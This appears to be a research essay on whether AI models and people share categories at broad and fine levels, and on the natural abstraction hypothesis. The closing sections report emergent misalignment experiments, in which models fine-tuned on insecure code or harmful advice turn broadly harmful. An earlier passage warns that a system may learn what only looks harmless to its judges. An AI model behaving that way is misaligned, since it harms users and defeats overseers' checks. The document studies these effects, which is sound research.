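The shared layout is strong enough to match vision models with language models without any examples of pictures paired with their captions. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) used a program that sorted the pictures into 30 clusters and the captions into another 30, then searched for the pairing that made the distances between clusters most alike in the two sets. The program used this rough match to rotate one model's patterns onto the other's, then refined the result.

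Across 21 pairs of models, an average of 15 percent of the other captions were closer to a picture than its own caption was. Random matching would give 50 percent. For CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pictures with captions, the figure was 0.06 percent.

The method also assigned new pictures to one of ten named classes, such as *bird*, *dog* and *truck*. It was right 47 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The models therefore share some information at the basic level as well as the superordinate level, but the result does not show how many of the mistakes stayed within the right broad class.

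*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) reports that standard measures distinguish matching pictures and captions from clearly wrong pairs, but are not sensitive enough to detect a caption that is wrong only in a detail.

### Vision models and people at three levels

Two models might agree with each other and still group things differently from people. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) compared vision models with people using sets of three pictures. People chose the odd one out, and the researchers checked whether the similarities between a model's representations of the pictures led to the same choice.

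There were three types of sets. Coarse sets contained things from broadly different categories, fine sets contained things from the same category, and boundary sets tested whether people and models noticed where one category ends and another begins. The preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports that 473 people took part. The researchers measured human agreement by comparing each person's answer with the majority answer of the others. The table shows the percentage of sets on which a choice matched. Guessing would give 33 percent.

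| Type of set | People with other people | Models before further training | Models after further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| coarse | 61.9 | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 |
| fine | 65.9 | 46.0 to 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 |
| boundary | 89.2 | 70.4 to 93.7 | up to 93.2 |

Results on coarse sets varied a great deal between models, though Muttenthaler and colleagues emphasise the poor ones. The worst model, a transformer trained to classify pictures, covered only 10 percent of the distance between guessing and human agreement on coarse sets, and 39 percent on fine sets. DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels, covered 84 percent on coarse sets and 75 percent on fine ones. Models that learn from pictures are therefore not always weak on broad relations. Training on narrow labels may contribute to the weakness, which would fit Mehta and Bonner's finding that networks trained on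 a few broad classes agree better with people.

To correct the models, the researchers adjusted the representations of one large vision model to match people's choices about 1,854 objects. They used this "teacher" to sort ImageNet's pictures into clusters, then made sets of three pictures, two from one cluster and one from another. Finally, they trained other models to reproduce the teacher's similarities for these sets.

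As expected, the further training moved pictures from the same basic-level category closer together, moved those from the same superordinate category somewhat closer, and moved those from different superordinate categories apart. One model had placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but after the training it placed them near other animals.

On coarse sets, the retrained models matched the majority answer more often than individual people did. A majority answer removes much of the variation between people, so this result does not mean that the models understand the categories better than people do.

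The changes also helped with other tasks. When the models had to recognise classes from one example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. A lizard is a more useful example of an animal if the model places lizards near other animals.

The retrained models also became more like one another, but they all learned from the same teacher, so this is not independent evidence of convergence. The new sets also favoured a hierarchy, because two pictures in each set always came from the same cluster.

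Adding language did not solve the problem by itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models that accept images and text, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models but did worse than the retrained ones. Both Gemini models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

The tests with Gemini measure similarity judgments rather than naming. A model could choose the same odd one out as a person and still say *robin* or *animal* where most people would say *bird*. It could also contradict itself across levels, for example by calling a picture a poodle and then denying that it shows a dog. Testing these abilities requires asking about the same picture at each level and checking whether the answers are consistent.

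### Language models and typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with people's judgments about words. It used 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychology studies of the 1970s, two of them by Rosch. Many of the categories are superordinate, such as *furniture* and *fruit*, but some, such as *bird*, are basic-level.

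The researchers sorted each model's representations of the words into as many clusters as there were human categories. They compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for identical groupings. All the models scored above chance. Scores averaged about 0.45 for the models' initial representations of the words and about 0.55 for each model's best layer.

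Larger models did not always score higher. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models about 100 times larger. Even word2vec scored close to modern models, which fits Nava and Wyart's finding that word counts contain much of the taxonomy.

Shani and colleagues then tested typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is. People rate an orange as a very typical fruit and a squash as a much less typical one. For most models, the rank correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2.

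The weak correlations with human typicality show that models and people organise the members of a category differently, but not that the models lack subordinate categories. A model with a correlation near zero might still distinguish oranges from squashes without placing oranges closer to the centre of *fruit*.

Neural networks don't inevitably fail this way. O'Connor and colleagues' attractor network accounted for people's typicality judgments, although it learned from features that people had listed. In Saxe and colleagues' theory, an item's typicality is its weight in the mode for its category. A bird that shares more features with other birds has a greater weight in the mode that separates birds from fish. Ordinary text may not reflect those features in the same proportions, since people often leave obvious facts unsaid.

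Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people do, but lose meaning in doing so. Their score for a set of categories combines the number of bits needed to identify an item's group with the spread of items around the group's centre. For example, if eight items are divided into two groups of four, identifying an item's group takes log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit. But the researchers measured the spread using the models' own representations, and their clustering method chooses groups that keep this spread small. The comparison therefore favours the models' groups over human categories from the start, and is weak evidence that human and model categories serve different goals.

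### Why the findings seem to conflict

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that many vision models miss broad distinctions that people make, while Shani and colleagues found that language models recover human categories, many of them superordinate. One reason for the difference is the training data. In a photo, a lizard on a leaf may look more like a plant than like a dog, but writers discuss lizards together with other animals.

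The tests also measure different things. Shani and colleagues tested whether members of a category cluster together, such as chairs and tables in a group separate from fruit. The nearest equivalent for vision models is the boundary test, in which many of them matched people about as often as people matched one another. The coarse test measures how very different categories are related, such as whether a lizard belongs with a bicycle or a strawberry. A model could group furniture, fruit and vehicles perfectly and still not relate those groups to one another as people do.

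The results on finer distinctions within categories do not really conflict. Most vision models fell well short of human agreement on sets from a single category, and language models were poor at judging typicality. The first test concerns which members of a category are most alike and the second concerns which are the best examples, so the models may be failing for different reasons. Giving language models the names of the objects in Muttenthaler and colleagues' pictures would separate the effect of the material from the effect of the test.

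### Networks, monkeys and children

Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, tested more than 200 trained networks, as well as macaques, adults and children in the United States, and Tsimane people, an Indigenous group from Bolivia. All had to choose the picture that best matched a sample. The three tasks involved similarity in appearance and meaning, the regularity of shapes, and relations between things.

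As the tasks became more abstract, both the networks' and the monkeys' choices differed more from those of human adults. Yet the networks' representations shared some structure with those of all the human groups. The degree of agreement depended on a network's design, size and training, including whether it had learned from language.

"Abstract" means something different here from "superordinate". Recognising two animals as animals depends on knowing what kind of things they are, which has to be ignored when recognising that two pictures show the same relation. The study is therefore better evidence about reasoning than about taxonomic levels. Li and colleagues suggest that networks which fail to behave like adults may resemble earlier stages of development or evolution. The similarity to monkeys fits this idea, but two systems can make equally unusual choices for different reasons.

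The table summarises the comparisons. The scores use different scales, so they cannot be ranked against one another.

| Study | Systems compared | Level tested | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saxe and colleagues | pairs of linear networks with the same data | all levels in the data | nearly identical similarities from small starting weights, but not from large ones |
| Huh and colleagues | vision and language models | ten nearest of 1,024 items, with no fixed category level | at most 0.16, higher for better language models |
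| Gröger and colleagues | 204 pairs of vision and language models | near neighbours and overall arrangement | trend with performance survives calibration for neighbours, but weakens for overall arrangement |
| You and colleagues | vision and language models | links between items at two scales | links agree increasingly as models grow, distances much less so |
| Koepke and colleagues | vision and language models | between and within ImageNet's classes | 84% of the agreement between vision models across classes, 77–85% within them |
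| Schnaus and colleagues | vision and language models, matched without pairs | ten mostly basic-level classes | 47% correct, where chance is 10% |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | vision models and people | relations between broad categories | 36–57% before further training, 66–69% after it; people 62% |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | vision models and people | differences within a category | 46–63% before further training, 59–63% after it; people 66% |
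| Shani and colleagues | more than 40 language models and people | superordinate and some basic-level categories | about 0.55 at the best layer, where chance is 0 and identical groups score 1 |
| Shani and colleagues | more than 40 language models and people | typicality within a category | correlation below 0.2 for most models |
| Li and colleagues | more than 200 networks, macaques, children and adults | three increasingly abstract tasks, not levels of a taxonomy | choices differ more from adults' as tasks become more abstract |

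## Whether the order of learning supports natural abstractions

Vision and language models agree more about broad distinctions than fine ones on several measures, and many networks learn broad distinctions first. Together these findings suggest a three-premise argument for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

1. Broad distinctions, such as the one between animals and plants, are among the strongest patterns in the data.
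2. A learner acquires strong patterns first, and from little data.
3. Systems that learn about the same world receive data with the same strong patterns.
4. Different systems therefore converge on broad categories first.

Each premise holds under some conditions, but the conclusion is only about the order in which categories are learned. A category can meet the best formal definition of a natural abstraction whether a system learns it early or late.

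### How strong broad distinctions are

A broad distinction is usually strong because it helps predict the features of many items. The order can reverse if neighbouring categories have opposite features, but a more common problem is that strength depends on how finely someone has divided the items.

In the linear theory, a group of K items that share F features has a strength of √(KF). Suppose ImageNet's 398 animal classes all share ten features, and the 120 or so dog breeds among them share 40 more. The animals then have a strength of √(398 × 10) ≈ 63 and the dogs √(120 × 40) ≈ 69, so *dog* is the stronger category. If ImageNet's makers had used a single class for all dogs, the strength would be about 53 for animals and 6 for dogs. This calculation is rough because it treats the two groups as separate, but it shows that the choice of labels can change which category is stronger even if the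 animals stay the same.

The strongest patterns also need not be kinds of thing. In small samples of text, they were mostly grammatical.

### What systems learn early

There is good evidence that networks starting with small random weights learn strong patterns first, but the evidence is weaker for infants, who may be born with useful connections.

Learning something early in training is also different from learning it from few examples, since a network may train on the same examples hundreds of times. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the best-known argument about small amounts of data, which is that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of identifying what a word could refer to before they hear it.

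A one-megabyte picture contains eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible pictures, and a rule for the word *dog* has to give a yes or no for each of them. Each example labeled yes or no can at best halve the number of remaining rules. A child who considered every possible rule would therefore need as many examples as there are pictures, while a child choosing among 32 candidate categories could need only five.

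This argument convinces me that people share a short list of candidates. But the words children learn so easily are mostly basic-level ones. Children are slower to learn *animal*, probably because of how adults use the word, so the argument gives no reason to think that *animal* is higher on the list than *dog*.

Other evidence for shared concepts has the same limitation. Wentworth and Lorell also cite interpretable structure inside neural networks and the success of merging separately trained networks. OpenAI's researchers found a unit in CLIP that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". That is impressive agreement with people, but Spider-Man is an individual, which is about as narrow as a category can be.

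### The same world through different senses

The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that systems converge on the same abstractions only if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. For instance, a system with a black-and-white camera will not form the category *blue*.

The post's example about goals is a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white. One system scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. A second scores points for making the outer rim white and the middle black. If both must keep their programs short, the first will probably come to treat the two halves as categories, and the second will probably do the same with the rim and the middle.

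However, each game starts from a random arrangement, so the colour of one square does not help predict the colour of any other. A system trying only to predict the grid would find no patterns in it. The example shows that categories can come from a system's goals even when the world contains none. It is less relevant to animals and plants, because their features do occur together.

A reply beneath the post defends the hypothesis, arguing that systems need mostly the same environment to converge on the same abstractions, but not the same senses. People cannot see radio waves or ultraviolet light, yet they found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. On this view, each environment offers a discrete set of natural abstractions. Highly capable systems can use nearly all of them, while weaker systems use subsets that depend more on their senses and goals. If capable, general-purpose systems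 with different goals failed to converge, that would count against the hypothesis.

This is a reasonable defence, but it weakens the argument from early learning, because every system is weak at the start of its training. If weak systems use different subsets, we should expect the least agreement on early categories, unless the broad categories happen to be in every subset.

Networks can also agree with each other on patterns that people don't use. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures so that the only useful clues left were ones people don't notice. Networks of different designs trained on these pictures still did well on ordinary ones, so the clues were real patterns in the data. Agreement among networks is therefore not enough to establish that a category is a human one, though richer data, such as moving scenes,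 might bring networks closer to people.

### Information found in many places

Inferring that a category is natural because it is learned early requires a definition of a natural abstraction. Wentworth describes natural abstractions as information that matters far away. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives a later version of this idea, in which they are information that is present in many places at once.

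The example there is a spinning gear. Averaging the rotational velocities of the atoms in any small patch of the metal gives a good estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning, but not the exact velocity of a single atom far from that patch.

Wentworth turns this into a procedure. We pick a patch of the gear, discard the positions and velocities of its atoms, and draw new ones at random that are consistent with all the other patches. The new atoms will move differently from the old ones, but their average rotation will still match the rest of the gear. We then repeat this for one patch after another. Any information about the original state that remains at the end must have been redundant. The procedure preserves the gear's speed but erases the details of individual atoms.

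### What two agents can guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell give a more precise account, using two imaginary agents, Alice and Bob. Both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. But each agent explains the observations with its own latent, a variable that the agent infers rather than observes directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent has a counterpart in Bob's model.

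Her latent, Λ, has to meet two conditions.

- **Mediation:** once Alice knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** Alice can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two distant chunks of gas at equilibrium. Alice can estimate it from either chunk, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about one chunk from the motion of the molecules in the other.

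The theorem is that Alice's natural latent is a function of any latent Bob could use, if Bob's also satisfies mediation. Mediation means that all the information X₁ and X₂ share passes through Bob's latent. Alice can compute hers from either observation alone, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it.

No other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ as his latent, because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. For the same reason, he could choose X₂. A latent that is a function of every latent Bob might choose must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

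The result also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. Either batch nearly determines whether most flips in the first batch were heads, with an average uncertainty of at most 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the bias also nearly determines this, with at most twice that uncertainty, about 0.12 bits.

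The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob already agree on their predictions and on what the two parts are, and some systems have no natural latent at all. Bob's latent may contain Alice's only in a form that is very hard to extract, like the text in an encrypted file. The theorem also applies only to finished models and doesn't cover how either agent learned.

Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect real systems to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything the parts have in common, which suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest summary that can be recovered from any one part, which suits a system that cannot rely on every input. They present both reasons as intuitions, and neither is a reason to expect a system to learn broad categories before narrow ones.

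### *Animal* and *dog*

To see which level of category fits the two conditions better, suppose a world contains equal numbers of dogs, cats, oaks and pines, and an observer gets two glimpses of the same thing. A clear glimpse identifies it exactly. A poor glimpse always distinguishes an animal from a plant, but it suggests the right kind of animal or plant only three times in four. Mistakes in the two glimpses are independent.

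The table gives the size of each failure in bits. The mediation failure is the information the glimpses still share once the observer knows the category. The redundancy failure is the uncertainty about the category that remains after one glimpse.

| Glimpses | Category | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clear | animal or plant | 1 | 0 |
| clear | dog, cat, oak or pine | 0 | 0 |
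| poor | animal or plant | 0.05 | 0 |
| poor | dog, cat, oak or pine | 0 | 0.81 |

When the glimpses are clear, both show whether the animal is a dog or a cat. The narrower categories capture this and fit perfectly, while *animal* leaves it out. When the glimpses are poor, *animal* fits almost perfectly and *dog* does not, because one glimpse is not enough to tell a dog from a cat.

This gives some support to the argument from early learning. Two learners who can extract only a little from each observation should both do best with broad categories. As their perception improves, the best-fitting categories become narrower.

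The natural latent need not be the basic-level category. If two clear glimpses of a dog each also revealed which of eight equally common breeds it belonged to, knowing only that it was a dog would leave three bits unexplained, and the breed would be the natural latent. A single atom, by contrast, would not even reveal that it came from a dog. Which category is the natural latent, if any, therefore depends on the size of the parts and on how much each reveals.

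The parts could also be groups of animals. A single dog is a poor guide to dogs in general, since it might have three legs, for example, but two large random samples of dogs give nearly the same picture of what dogs are like. For *animal*, the parts would be groups of different kinds, such as dogs and robins in one group and salmon and frogs in the other.

In Saxe and colleagues' evolutionary data, the branches below a branching point of the tree are independent given the features at that point, so mediation holds exactly. If a feature has a 5 percent chance of flipping between the branching point and each kind below it, one kind matches the original feature 95 percent of the time, and the majority value among three kinds matches it 99.3 percent of the time. With large enough groups of kinds, the features at a branching point come close to being a natural latent, whether that point is above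 all animals or above all breeds of dog.

*Animal* and *dog* can both be natural abstractions, over different parts of the world, and being broader doesn't by itself make a category a better candidate. Being a natural abstraction is also different from being learned early. In the four-item table, flying and swimming separate the canary from the salmon as reliably as moving and having roots separate animals from plants, but the network learns about flying and swimming later.

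### Early categories that systems lose or don't use

A system might learn a category early and later rely on it less. For example, image classifiers partly lose their hierarchy of categories late in training, because every mistake counts as equally bad under their labels. Defenders of the natural abstractions hypothesis can fairly reply that this task is artificial, and that broad categories would be more useful to a system that had to predict many different things.

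A harder objection to answer is that a system may have a category without using it. The language model Qwen3 14B seemed to do this with the parent categories of organisms. The theorem about natural latents does not answer this objection, because it guarantees only that the information is present.

### Agreement at the edges

Two systems can also agree on typical cases and disagree on unusual ones. Suppose 90 percent of test items are typical animals or plants, and the systems agree on all of those but on only half of the rest. Their overall agreement is 95 percent, which suggests a shared category. That score doesn't show whether they disagree about corals, viruses or toy ducks.

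Some vision models matched people well on sets of pictures designed to test category boundaries. But people rarely disagreed with one another about those sets, so few of the sets can have been hard cases.

Fuzzy category edges are compatible with the natural abstractions hypothesis. A bell-shaped cluster of points has no boundary that encloses all its members, but its average and spread describe it completely. Two systems that shared the average and spread would also agree on which cases were doubtful. This prediction is testable, and checking it would test the hypothesis better than counting agreements on clear cases such as robins and oaks.

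### Many descriptions of the same thing

Redundancy depends on how someone divides the world into parts. For example, two particles might always be close together, either both near position 10 or both near −10. Which side the pair is on is then redundant information, because either particle's position is enough to tell. A physicist could instead describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. This description contains the same information without the redundancy, because only the midpoint shows which side the pair is on.

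The usual reply is that some descriptions fit the world better than others. Influences travel from place to place, and eyes and ears receive signals from particular places, so it is natural to divide the world into local regions. This seems right for raw observations but less clearly right for the inside of a neural network, where training can combine the inputs in unexpected ways, as in CLIP's division between big cats and fruit.

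Models with identical behaviour can have different internal states. In one of Cifuentes's examples, a machine with two states and a machine with four both alternate between 0 and 1. This difference is harmless because merging pairs of states turns the larger machine into the smaller one. Earlier work had shown that such merging does not always lead to a single smallest model, and Cifuentes proved that tolerating small mismatches does not solve the problem. The exceptions are linear models and models in which the current state, the action and the result together determine the next state. Whether large neural networks are similar enough to either type to avoid the problem is an empirical question.

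### *Harm* and human values

Researchers in AI alignment care about shared categories mainly because people use them to express what they want. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that to follow human values, an AI system must represent the concepts people use and build its own goals from them. Knowing what people mean by *harm* is not enough if none of the system's goals refer to harm. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, proposes understanding abstraction well enough to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target, then directing the system's own search towards it.

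This plan would be much easier if *harm* were as natural an abstraction as *animal*. The things people care about, such as other people, pain or a forest, seem to be good candidates for natural abstractions because they leave traces in many places. How to weigh these things against each other is a more doubtful candidate. People from distant cultures who argue over liberty can usually understand what they disagree about, but they may never agree on how much liberty matters.

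A system that learns coarse distinctions before fine ones may quickly learn the broad difference between good and bad outcomes, but safety often depends on the finer difference between what is harmless and what only looks harmless to the people judging it.

Suppose a linear network has to predict both whether an action is harmful and whether people would call it harmful, with each answer coded as +1 or −1. If the two answers agree for 98 percent of actions, the pattern in which they agree is √(0.98/0.02) = 7 times as strong as the pattern in which they differ, so the network would take roughly seven times as long to learn the difference. Real systems are not linear and will not follow this figure, but the direction of the effect is worrying. Early success with *harm* would be poor evidence that a system had learned to distinguish what is harmful from what people would call harmful, which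 is the part of the concept people most need it to have.

### From narrow training to broad misbehaviour

Some recent experiments suggest that language models learn a general kind of bad behaviour more easily than a specific one. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In a 2026 paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued that this general misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task.

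This finding shows that a general solution can be easier to reach than a narrow one. It resembles coarse-to-fine learning, with *give harmful answers* as the broad category and *give harmful medical answers* as the narrow one. But it is not evidence that *animal* is learned before *dog*, because the experiments tested how models behave rather than how they classify things, and the models had already learned an enormous amount from text before the harmful training began.

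Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also found that the effect is less general than it first appears. They collected 822 prompts that could be answered harmfully, and measured how far the original model's representation of each prompt was from the average of the harmful training examples. After training the models on those examples, they had another model score the answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so prompts further from the training examples tended to draw less harmful answers. Before the harmful training, the correlation was −0.07.

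The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates the strength of the trend, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best result, though many other layers showed the same trend. The result is still consistent with Saxe and colleagues' networks, which generalized a new fact about the canary to other items in proportion to how similar their representations were to the canary's.

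The format of the examples also mattered. Presenting the same content in a different format, for example by turning medical advice into computer code, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average.

The most troubling result for a plan that depends on finding a concept of harm inside a model is that models trained on different harmful datasets can develop different internal directions for misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had reported that the directions were nearly the same. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model, but found almost no similarity (−0.04) between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the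 rate to 15.3 percent.
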